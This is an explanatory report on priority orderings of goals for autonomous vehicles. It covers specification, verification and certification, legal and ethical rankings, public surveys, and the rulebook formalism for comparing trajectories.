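# Priority orderings of goals for autonomous vehicles: specification, verification and certification

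## What an ordering of goals is, and three things a guarantee could mean

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or truck driven by a computer. It has to reach its destination, follow traffic rules, spare its passengers hard braking and avoid hurting anyone, but sometimes it cannot do all of these at once. A priority ordering of goals sets in advance which goals give way when they conflict. A simple ordering puts protecting life first, then avoiding collisions, then avoiding damage. Engineers write such orderings into software, and legislators write them into law. It is harder to establish what anyone can then promise about the vehicle, partly because "guarantee" can mean at least three different things.

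### The driving system

Driving software does four jobs many times a second. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning compares possible paths and selects one, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. Choosing the destination and route is not part of this work under the United Nations definition, as summarised in *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by the vendor AUTOCRYPT.

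An autonomous vehicle applies its ranking of goals in the planning step, so the ranking's effect depends on earlier steps. The planner can prioritize avoiding a child over avoiding a cardboard box only if the perception system has distinguished between them.

The engineering standards body SAE defines the usual six-level scale of automation in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 a person does all the driving, and at Levels 1 and 2 the system assists while the person keeps watching the road. At Level 3 the person may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system drives without needing a person to take over, but only under certain conditions, and a Level 5 system does so everywhere. The level belongs to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. Automatic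 emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it acts only briefly and leaves the driver's role unchanged. From Level 3 up, avoiding crashes is part of the system's job.

At those levels the ranking has to exist in advance. A human driver improvises in the last second before a crash, but Goodall (2014) points out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that a programmer decided the automated vehicle's logic for that moment months or years earlier.

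The "certain conditions" of Level 4 are called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which the system is meant to work. A guarantee about a driving system covers only its behaviour inside that domain, so a guarantee for a robotaxi on dry city streets does not extend to a snowbound mountain pass.

### Goals and their order

A goal is something the vehicle should achieve or avoid, together with a way to tell whether it failed, or how badly. The "how badly" is a violation score, a number that is zero for full compliance and grows with the breach. An ordering is total if it ranks every pair of goals. It is partial if it leaves some pairs open, as a designer might with comfort and punctuality. (A rulebook, in the technical sense, is a finite set of goals with violation scores and an ordering that may be partial.)

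The strictest way to use a ranking is lexicographic, like the ordering of words in a dictionary. The vehicle compares two paths on the highest goal and considers the next goal only if they tie. Suppose one path wrecks three empty parked cars and another breaks a cyclist's leg. If the top goal is "protect life", read to include injury, the first path wins, and it would still win if it wrecked thirty cars. With a weighted sum, enough damaged cars would outweigh the broken leg. Goodall describes a primitive version in which the vehicle adds up, for each path, the severity of every possible outcome times its probability. This requires a common unit for death, injury and property damage, which Goodall considers the morally difficult part of the formula.

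Both kinds of ranking appear in research prototypes. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a software agent that has a total order over principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and picks the action whose violations are least serious under that order. Other components, not the agent, label each action with the principles it breaks. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) assigns values to whole combinations of goals. In its example, car A has an obstacle ahead and its goal is to change lane at once, while car B approaches fast in the lane beside it. Both cars rank avoiding a collision first. They cannot meet all their goals together, so they settle on the most valuable set that some joint strategy can achieve: neither collides, B keeps its speed, and A waits.

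Rankings stated in ordinary language can be ambiguous. Charisi and colleagues report a German ministry's plan under which "property damage takes always precedence over personal injury". Read literally, this makes protecting property more important than protecting people. The ministry must have meant that a car should damage property rather than injure a person, but a programmer needs a rule with only one possible meaning.

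### Specification, verification, certification

Hence the specification, a precise statement of what the vehicle is supposed to do. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, survey how engineers write one. Many use temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The requirement to keep clear of an obstacle becomes

$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\ \mathrm{dist}(\mathit{vehicle}, \mathit{obstacle}) \ge d_{\min}$$

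which reads: at all future times, the distance between vehicle and obstacle is at least $d_{\min}$. A destination goal takes the form "eventually, within T seconds, at the target". Traffic law resists this treatment, because duties like "reasonable care" have no agreed formula, and the surroundings resist it too. Engineers therefore often write the specification as a contract: if other road users behave within stated limits, the vehicle will do such and such.

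A formula of this kind is either true or false of a given trip. "Always no collision" is false whether a collision scrapes a mirror or kills someone. Once a collision is certain, the formula no longer distinguishes a good response from a terrible one. Rankings and violation scores make that distinction possible.

Verification means showing, by proof or by test, that a system meets its specification. The most popular kind of proof, according to Charisi and colleagues, is model checking, in which a tool checks every possible execution of the system against the formal requirement. They doubt that anyone can do this for a complete vehicle, because vehicles are so complex and learned components such as image recognition are hard to describe symbolically, but they think it is feasible for core parts. Validation is a separate check of whether the specification itself is right.

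Certification is a decision by a recognised body that the evidence meets a standard. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) calls it a legal rather than a scientific assessment, so a certificate can rest on evidence well short of proof. In everyday use, the verb "certify" has a looser meaning. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that, under Texas rules due at the end of May 2026, companies "certify" in writing that their own vehicles can obey traffic law. A system that no recognised body has assessed against a standard is uncertified, though it may be legal to use.

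### Where the three goals overlap

Protecting life, avoiding collisions and avoiding damage are goals that mostly overlap. Nearly every way a car can kill someone involves a collision, and nearly every collision does damage. On an ordinary day, the same action is best for all three goals. Their order matters only when no single action is best for all of them.

On 1 March 2026, an ambulance was on its way to a mass shooting in Austin when a driverless Waymo taxi stopped across the street in front of it. The Austin Chronicle reported that a commander of the local emergency medical service told city committees this happened about eight minutes after the first emergency call, and that the ambulance took another route. A police officer got into the car and drove it away within two minutes of arriving, and officials told The Texas Tribune that the delay did not significantly hinder the response.

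The car hit nothing and damaged nothing, so its violation score was zero on the two lower goals, but it was at least in danger of failing the highest. Whatever made this car stop, a planner whose effective top goal is to avoid collisions will rate standing still highly almost anywhere, including in front of an ambulance. This was not an isolated case. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), described a pattern of driverless vehicles entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters, and refused to treat such scenes as rare "edge cases".

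So "protect life" needs a violation score that covers harm by obstruction as well as collisions with people. Such a score is awkward to build because the person at risk may be several streets away, out of range of the car's sensors.

### A pedestrian at fifteen metres

Now a case where the top goal fails through a collision. A car travels at 50 km/h, which is 13.9 m/s. Its system takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The stopping distance is the distance covered while reacting plus the distance covered while braking:

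$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 6.9 + 12.1 = 19\ \text{m}$$

A pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead. After the reaction time 8.1 m remain, and over that distance braking brings the car down to

$$\sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 8.1} \approx 8\ \text{m/s}$$

or about 29 km/h. If the car only brakes and the pedestrian does not get clear, it hits the pedestrian at that speed, with a third of its original kinetic energy.

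A **guarantee of outcome** promises that the vehicle always achieves the top goal. No software can guarantee this, because the tyres limit how hard the vehicle can brake. Some situations are what roboticists call inevitable collision states, a term Goodall takes from Fraichard and Asama, in which a collision follows whatever the vehicle does next. Better sensors would not eliminate these states. Goodall gives the example of a car waiting at a red light, boxed in by other cars, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind.

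Under a **guarantee of priority**, the vehicle never gives up the top goal for a lower one, even when it cannot fully achieve the top goal. If the street offers no way round the pedestrian, full braking is the best available action for the pedestrian's life, so a car that brakes fully meets the guarantee even if it still hits them. If instead there were empty parked cars along the kerb, and the system could steer into them without hurting its passengers, steering would break the two lower goals but protect the highest. A system that kept straight to avoid vehicle damage would break the guarantee, even though it would hit the pedestrian at the same 29 km/h as the car with no way round. Fisher and colleagues argue that a certifier sometimes has to know why a system acted as well as what it did. They contrast a car that speeds because it is mistaken about the speed limit with one that speeds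 because it computes that this is the only way to avoid an accident.

With the same brakes and reaction time, however, a car doing 43 km/h would have stopped within the 15 m. Driving at 50 instead saves about eleven seconds per kilometre. On a strict reading of the priority, the system traded a life for those eleven seconds. The same reading leads to Goodall's example of a car that never leaves the driveway, because entering traffic carries some risk of injuring someone. A usable guarantee of priority has to state when it starts to apply, or how small a risk to life must be before lower goals count.

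It is hard to determine when a collision has become unavoidable. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) identifies two opposite errors. A system may classify a collision as unavoidable while there is still room to escape, and so start preparing for impact too early, or it may detect an unavoidable collision too late to soften it.

Under a **guarantee of bounded risk**, the chance or expected severity of violating the top goal stays below a stated limit. A single encounter with a pedestrian can't confirm or refute this guarantee, because the risk depends on how often people step out inside the stopping distance and how severely they are injured. To use invented numbers, if a vehicle hits someone this way once in 10 million km and one such impact in twenty is fatal, this hazard alone causes an average of one death per 200 million km, which is within some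 limits and outside others. The rate would change if the same fleet moved to streets with many schools, even if its software stayed the same.

Aviation authorities already take this approach, using fatality rates per 100,000 flight hours, as Sogokon and colleagues note. So does the UN regulation for driverless systems, whose benchmark is driving at least as good as a competent human's (UN News, 2026). A UN vehicle forum adopted the regulation in June 2026, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

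A real collision closely resembles the worked example. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard struck a nine-year-old crossing midblock in a Santa Monica school zone, according to the federal accident investigators' preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had come out from behind an SUV. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact and that the child suffered minor injuries, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The company maintained that the car performed exactly as planned, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

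That is a claim about priority, and the bad outcome does not refute it. But the claim mainly concerns the moments after the child appeared. When NHTSA (2026) opened its investigation, it noted the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles nearby, all of which are relevant to the speed the car had chosen beforehand. With the worked example's brakes and reaction time, a car at 17 mph needs 7.4 m to stop, and one at 10 mph needs 3.5 m.

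### Which evidence bears on which guarantee

Legal texts and surveys establish which goal people want ranked first, and sometimes how much risk they will accept, but they are not evidence that any vehicle complies. Mathematics can show whether a ranking is coherent and always yields a best choice, given the scores fed into it, but those scores are still a matter of human judgement.

The guarantee of priority is the best suited to proof. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) gives a small example of a decision program with a verified property. When a collision is unavoidable, the program picks a direction with low damage to the vehicle if there is one, and otherwise a direction with moderate damage. The property covers the program's choice and does not prevent the crash. It also holds relative to the program's information, which may be wrong. Damm and colleagues observe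 that a strategy can succeed in every world that is possible given the vehicle's information and still fail in the real one because a sensor was wrong. A proof of outcome also requires assumptions about everyone else on the road.

Engineers can simulate the pedestrian scenario many times, with and without the parked cars, and count how often the planner gives up a higher-priority goal for a lower-priority one. These counts support an estimate of real-world risk only to the extent that hazards occur as often in the simulation as they do on the road. A certificate adds no new facts about the vehicle, but a certifier can require evidence that the manufacturer would not otherwise produce.

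Road records bear most directly on bounded risk. They seldom show which other paths a car could have taken, so they are poor evidence about priority, and a single death caused by the car refutes a guarantee of outcome. Using road records to establish a bound on risk requires many miles of driving. In the 2009 US figures that Goodall uses, one vehicle was involved in a fatal crash for every 65 million miles driven. A fleet exactly that safe would cover $n$ million miles without a fatal crash with probability $e^{-n/65}$, which drops below 1% only at about 300 million miles. For crashes of every kind, the corresponding distance is 725,000 miles. Both distances assume that the system stays the same throughout, but driving software changes with every update.

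## What laws, ethics codes and surveys put first

The German transport ministry (BMVI)'s *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (June 2017) sets out twenty rules for automated driving. The minister appointed the commission in 2016, with a former constitutional judge as chair and members who included philosophers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Rule 7 puts protecting human life first when a hazardous situation proves unavoidable despite every precaution. The software must then accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person.

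Three later texts put the same goal first. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021, and section 1e now requires an accident-prevention system that gives human life the highest priority (translation from *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*). In 2022, the European Union adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. The Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. The International Organization for Standardization published voluntary guidance in 2023 as ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)*.

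| Text | Life, animals, property | Personal characteristics | Occupants and people outside | One life against several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMVI, 2017 | People's lives and bodies above animals and property; commentary puts highly developed animals above simple property damage | Ban on any distinction | Those who create the traffic risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved; occupants have no duty to sacrifice themselves | No offsetting of victims, but general programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable" |
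| Road Traffic Act, section 1e | Life first; no stated order for animals and property | Ban on weighting | No rule | No rule |
| European Union, 2022 text | Life first; no stated order for animals and property | Ban on weighting | Lives outside must not rank below lives inside | No rule |
| ISO, 2023 | Life above property and minor injury; no rank for animals | Advice against using them | No harming occupants to protect others | The larger number if the difference is clear, otherwise whoever the vehicle detects first |

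### Differences below the top goal

In the earlier choice between breaking a cyclist's leg and wrecking thirty cars, Rule 7 puts the cyclist first because it covers injury as well as death. The Road Traffic Act gives the highest rank only to life. Its German wording also requires the system to consider the importance of the competing interests, which presumably favours the cyclist, but the act leaves the weighing to the designer. ISO does not rank serious injury against property.

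In its commentary, the commission raised doubts about its own rule, giving two cases in which sparing a person now could hurt more people later: the vehicle might damage a road tanker, which then spills its oil, or equipment whose loss brings down a city's power grid. To account for such cases, a vehicle would have to predict the injuries that follow from property damage. The commission kept the simple rule anyway, arguing that engineers could build it and that it would prevent the most harm in most cases. That is a defence of rule 7 as a rule of thumb, although the same commentary calls the priority of life "unconditional".

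The texts also differ on when the priority applies. In rule 7 and the Road Traffic Act, it applies once harm is unavoidable. The EU regulation lists it among the duties of ordinary driving, next to keeping a safe speed and distance, so it affects the choice between driving at 50 and 43 km/h before any pedestrian appears. If a pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction, the regulation allows a collision only if the vehicle slows by at least 20 km/h before impact. The car in the earlier example, which slowed from 50 to 29 km/h, would just meet this requirement.

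None of the four texts ranks protecting life first, avoiding collisions second and limiting damage third. The EU regulation comes closest to relating the first two. In several scenarios where the vehicle can no longer avoid a collision, it may switch from avoiding the impact to softening it only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that this makes occupants and other road users safer. Human safety can therefore override collision avoidance, but this clause contains no such exception for reducing repair costs.

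The EU regulation and ISO can lead to different actions when occupants are at risk. Suppose a car can save a pedestrian's life only by steering into a wall and breaking its passenger's arm. The EU's priority for life favours steering into the wall. ISO calls it laudable to shield another road user if the passengers stay unharmed, but advises against the manoeuvre if it would harm them. The commission's answer depends on who counts as "involved" in creating the risk. The passenger does and a pedestrian on the pavement presumably does not, but it is less clear whether a cyclist does.

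The regulation's braking figures contain a more detailed ranking. Hard braking can throw standing bus passengers to the floor, so the regulation assumes that a bus carrying them brakes at only 2.4 m/s² when a car cuts in, but at 6 m/s² when a pedestrian or cyclist is in the way. When the bus and the car are closing at 30 km/h, the bus must avoid the collision only if it has at least 1.9 seconds, compared with 0.94 seconds for a vehicle whose passengers are all belted in. The regulation therefore puts standing passengers' safety ahead of avoiding some collisions with cars, but assumes harder braking to protect pedestrians and cyclists.

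ISO's guidance is less settled than its row in the table suggests. One of its policies is to limit harm to other road users even if that means breaking traffic law. This conflicts with the maxim printed beneath it, that a vehicle must not surprise others, which ISO explains by saying that unlawful acts are unforeseeable and "should, therefore, not be allowed". The guidance sets no requirements for the outcomes of ethical decisions, according to its scope statement, and it presents its list of policies as an example that producers in other cultures may change.

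### Newer texts with a safety level but no ranking

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The UK government published a draft on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the consultation was due to close on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft lists ten principles, including obeying traffic law, behaving predictably, interacting safely with emergency services and improving road safety for all. The numbering implies no rank. The draft does not state which takes priority when obeying a rule conflicts with minimising harm, and it does not mention animals or property damage.

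The draft sets a threshold that the vehicle must be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. It also has a fairness condition that a vehicle should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to one group of road users. This condition is the closest the draft comes to a rule on weighing the safety of occupants against that of people outside the vehicle.

The principle on traffic law does introduce one ranking, through the Highway Code. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) went through all 307 of the Code's rules by hand for *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*. They found an implicit hierarchy in which a police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. This hierarchy ranks sources of instruction, not kinds of harm. They also found that the vast majority of the rules do not apply in emergencies,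 when a ranking of harms would matter most.

As in the British draft, the UN regulation's benchmark and reported requirements concern how safe the whole system must be and do not rank goals. The benchmark is a competent human driver. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management, test credibly and supply structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk.

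Regulators are moving towards what this report calls bounded risk. This is practical because nobody has to decide in advance whether preventing an oil spill matters more than preventing a broken leg. But unlike a priority rule, a threshold for average safety allows a manufacturer to use a planner that endangers a pedestrian to protect the car's bumper, provided this happens rarely enough.

### What people choose when researchers ask them

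Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran six online surveys with 1,928 US residents. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% approved when the sacrifice would save one pedestrian. But respondents were much less willing to own such a car. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying an autonomous vehicle was 59 without government regulation and 21 if regulation required the car to sacrifice passengers to save more people.

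So the same people can rank goals one way as citizens and another way as customers, and a survey that covers only their views as citizens will overstate support for the rule. All of these answers were stated intentions, given when hardly anyone could ride in a driverless car, let alone buy one.

The best-known survey is *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues. Visitors to a website chose which of two groups a self-driving car would kill in an unavoidable accident. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The two groups varied in nine respects, including species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and the researchers estimated how much each difference changed the chance of being spared. The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over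 fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than old characters'. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak.

The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a group of mostly Latin American countries.

Critics object to the sample, the question and the scenarios. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers themselves reported that most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The large sample makes the estimates precise for visitors to the site but does not make those visitors representative. The question also forced them to choose whom to save. Bigman and Gray (*Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020) added the option of treating both sides equally, and most people chose it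 for characteristics such as age and sex. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base a policy on the original results, because the original respondents could not say that age should not count.

Every outcome in the website's scenarios is certain. Nyholm and Smids argue in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that this certainty separates trolley problems from real crash planning, where engineers must choose between risks. BMVI similarly noted in 2017 that no system then had the information to reliably forecast an accident's consequences. Collenette and colleagues report that Henry Prakken, a law and AI researcher, would rather have designers concentrate on safe and anticipatory driving than on trolley problems.

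*The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), by Helou, Dusi and colleagues, avoids most of these objections by asking about ordinary driving. The researchers took 92 traffic scenarios, produced several ways of driving through each, and had annotators say which of two drives they preferred. They scored how badly every drive violated each of 14 driving rules written by experts. Then they compared the annotators' choices with those implied by a rulebook they had drawn up from the 14 rules without looking at the data.

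Statistical models predicted people's preferences from the 14 scores with high accuracy. The hand-made rulebook did somewhat worse than the trained models, but a reader could see why it ranked one drive above another. The disagreements helped identify rules that needed changing and rules that were missing.

This is better evidence about the lower goals than either trolley-style survey, because people judged whole drives without being told which value was at stake. But the 92 scenarios cover only a small part of the situations a car encounters, and a ranking that matches most choices in ordinary traffic can still be wrong in the rare cases its top goal is meant for.

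British research from 2025 and 2026 has mainly concerned how safe the vehicles should be, not which goal should come first. The transport department commissioned six workshops in three locations, where participants gave moderate support to the "careful and competent" standard, and more once they understood that it is higher than average driving. They found the phrase somewhat ambiguous and described it in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than crash statistics. In a separate call for evidence between June and September 2025, some respondents complained that the standard was too low, while industry respondents warned that a higher one would be impossible to measure. In a survey cited by the UK government, DG Cities found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that a standard above the careful and competent driver could significantly raise public support.

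### Where law and opinion agree and clash

Both law and public opinion put humans before animals. Moral Machine respondents did so by a wide margin in every region covered. Nobody seems to have surveyed millions of people on whether a car should hit a person or a parked van, but a large majority would probably choose the van.

Surveys and ethics texts conflict most clearly over age. Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly favoured sparing the young, while the German and EU texts forbid any weighting by personal characteristics. Bigman and Gray's result makes the conflict look smaller, since many people evidently don't want age to count when they are given another option.

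In Bonnefon and colleagues' survey, 76% of respondents approved of sacrificing a passenger to save ten pedestrians. ISO advises against such a sacrifice, and the German commission would not impose it on anyone as a duty. As prospective buyers, however, the same respondents were closer to ISO's position.

**One life against several.** Survey respondents mostly want the car to save the larger number of people. The German commission could not agree on whether it should. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court, ruling on a law that would have allowed the military to shoot down a hijacked airliner, held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The commission followed that ruling, but thought a general program to minimise casualties might be acceptable if it reduced the risk to every road user equally, before anyone knew who the victims would be. It compared such a program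 to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand.

That condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of five. Someone equally likely to be any of the six has this chance of being hit if the car chooses by coin toss:

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac16+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac56=\tfrac12$$

If the car always hits the smaller number of people, that person's chance of being hit falls to 1/6, so the rule is in their interest. For a cycle courier who always rides alone, the chance rises from 1/2 to 1. The casualty-minimising rule saves lives overall but shifts risk towards people who travel alone. The British draft's wording about a disproportionate increase in risk would raise the same problem. The commission left open a further case, in which several people are already in imminent danger and the car can only affect how many die.

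ISO says a vehicle should save the larger number of people when the difference is evident, and otherwise attend to whoever it detected first. The second rule avoids comparing people, but its outcome depends on the sensors. If a system detects adults sooner than small children, the rule would favour adults, and age would affect the decision even though no one had programmed it to.

**Small risks to life against certain damage.** A car might have to scrape a parked car to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of killing a cyclist. On a strict lexicographic reading, it should do so even if the chance is one in a billion. None of these texts states a probability of death below which property damage can outweigh the risk. The EU regulation does suggest an indicative limit for market introduction of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 500 million km at an average of 50 km/h, though manufacturers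 may use other measures. Such a limit caps the total risk but does not specify how much damage a planner should accept to reduce a small risk to life. The surveys don't answer this either, because their trolley-style questions described certain deaths.

**The order of the lower goals**

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle that can either risk hitting a pet or damage itself. BMVI's commentary favours the pet if it is a highly developed animal, nobody risks injury and the property damage is "simple (calculable)". Section 1e and the EU regulation do not settle the case. The Moral Machine compared pets with people, not with vehicle damage. Of these studies, only *The Reasonable Crowd* has direct evidence on comfort, progress and minor traffic rules.

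### Who should set the order

One argument for using surveys is that autonomous vehicles need public acceptance. Awad and colleagues argue that an ethically sound solution is of little use if the public rejects it and stays with human drivers. Another argument is democratic, since everyone on the road bears the risk but only a few people write the software. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) took the democratic approach furthest in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used Moral Machine data from 1.3 million people to model individual preferences, then combined the modelled preferences with a voting rule to make a choice in each new dilemma.

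However, a majority's preference does not justify overriding someone's rights, and the ban on weighing age or sex exists for cases where a majority would want to weigh them. Survey answers also depend on the wording, as the equal-treatment option showed, and on whether people answer as citizens or buyers. A system that learns from forced choices will reproduce the majority's preferences along with these effects of wording and role.

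The German commission's objection goes beyond surveys. It gives the example of a driver on a hillside road who must either go over the cliff or risk killing children playing ahead. A human driver can decide whether to accept his own death, but in an automated car somebody else has made that decision in advance, perhaps correctly. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, appeared under the quotation "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But if a dilemma is left unprogrammed, somebody still has to choose the car's default response, and the passenger still doesn't make the decision. Even a default of braking in the lane determines who bears the risk.

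Legislatures have the better claim to set the highest priorities and the prohibitions, because courts can review their laws and voters can remove legislators. Surveys are more useful for goals that the law leaves unranked, if they ask about situations that cars meet on the road. Rakow and colleagues propose a procedure for this in which designers start with rough assumptions about people's values, use a model to find situations where those values conflict, show the situations to the people affected, and revise. In their example, a car passes a cyclist at a legal distance, but the cyclist still feels intimidated. Discussing variants of the scene could reveal that noise or splashing water matters as well as distance. A question about whether safety outranks efficiency would probably miss this.

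## The mathematics of ranked goals

The EU regulation ranks human life above animals and property but doesn't rank those two against each other. A planner's specification should record both the ranking and the gap. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) presents a formalism that can do this, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues devised at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars owned by the parts supplier Aptiv.

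### Rules, ranks and comparisons

A rule, in their sense, is a function that takes a trajectory and returns a violation score:

$$r : \Xi \to \mathbb{R}_{\ge 0}$$

Here $\Xi$ is the set of possible trajectories, each covering the car and everyone around it. Comfort and a short route can be rules too. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), rules come from traffic law, local culture and consumers' expectations. The formalism has no category of forbidden trajectories. Even if every available outcome is terrible, the car must choose one, and the scores still apply.

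A rulebook ranks its finite set of rules by a preorder, which means that if rule A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Two rules can be related in three ways, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions ranks strictly above using turn signals correctly. Staying on the drivable area and respecting the lane's direction rank equally. The safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable, which is how a rulebook would record the gap in the EU text.

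Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, $x$ does better on some rule of strictly higher rank. With $r' > r$ for "$r'$ outranks $r$", this reads:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y) \text{ there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

If $x$ is at least as good as $y$ but not the other way round, $x$ is strictly better. When all the rules are ranked in a single order with no ties, this comparison is lexicographic.

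If $x$ does better on one of two rules and worse on the other, and no higher rule separates the trajectories, then neither trajectory is at least as good as the other, whether the two rules have equal rank or are incomparable. Equal rank and incomparability differ in how a later designer may change the rulebook. Equal rank means that the two rules have been judged to matter equally, so the designer may merge them into one weighted score but may not put one above the other. Incomparability means that their relative priority is undecided, and the designer may still set it.

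Comparisons that sound reasonable can form a cycle. Suppose a planner compares trajectories in pairs and prefers the one that does better on more rules, and three trajectories score (1,2,3), (2,3,1) and (3,1,2), where lower is better. The first beats the second on two of the three rules, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, so the planner has no best choice.

Censi and colleagues prove that rulebooks never produce such a cycle. Suppose $x$ is at least as good as $y$, and $y$ at least as good as $z$, but $x$ does worse than $z$ on some rule $r$. Then on $r$ either $x$ does worse than $y$ or $y$ does worse than $z$. In either case, the definition requires a higher rule on which that pair's order is reversed. Let $s$ be a highest rule above $r$ on which the three trajectories do not all tie, which exists because the set of rules is finite. On $s$, $x$ can't do worse than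 $y$, because $x$ would then have to do better than $y$ on a still higher rule, where all three tie. For the same reason, $y$ can't do worse than $z$. So $x$ does better than $z$ on $s$, which outranks $r$, and $x$ is at least as good as $z$. A cycle would require $z$ to be strictly better than $x$, so none can occur. Any finite list of candidate trajectories therefore contains at least one that no other candidate beats.

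### Four ways past an obstacle

The 2019 paper illustrates this with a car that has an obstacle in its lane. Trajectory *a* ends behind the obstacle, *b* squeezes past it inside the lane, and *c* and *d* cross the lane boundary to leave more room. For simplicity, three of the four rules give scores of only 0 or 1.

| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage: the obstacle stops the car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
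| Lane keeping: the car crosses the boundary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearance: the car passes too close | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | shortest | second | third | longest |

The rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between and incomparable to each other. Trajectory *a* ranks below all the others because it does worst on blockage. Trajectory *c* ranks above *d* because they differ only in length and *c* is shorter. Trajectory *b* does better than *c* on lane keeping but worse on clearance, so the two are incomparable and the planner may choose either.

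Two trajectories are equivalent under a rulebook only if they have the same score on every rule. Incomparable trajectories such as *b* and *c* should therefore not be treated as tied. Since *b* is also incomparable with *d*, doing so would make *c* and *d* tied as well, even though *c* is strictly better than *d*.

If the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, the order becomes *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, it becomes *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*. Both orders are consistent with the original rulebook, which already placed *a* last and *c* ahead of *d*.

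### Fixing the top and adding below it

That last step is an instance of priority refinement, which adds a ranking between rules that had none. It is one of three operations that Censi and colleagues allow on a finished rulebook. Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for instance by a weighted sum with positive weights. Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones, where it may break ties. They prove that each operation preserves every strict preference between trajectories.

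Adding a rule above the lowest priority level can remove or reverse a rulebook's existing preferences. Suppose a regulator's rulebook ranks swerving into a parked car as better than hitting a pedestrian. If the manufacturer adds "stay in lane" without ranking it against "protect life", the two manoeuvres become incomparable and the regulator's preference is lost. If the manufacturer ranks "stay in lane" above "protect life", the car stays in its lane and hits the pedestrian.

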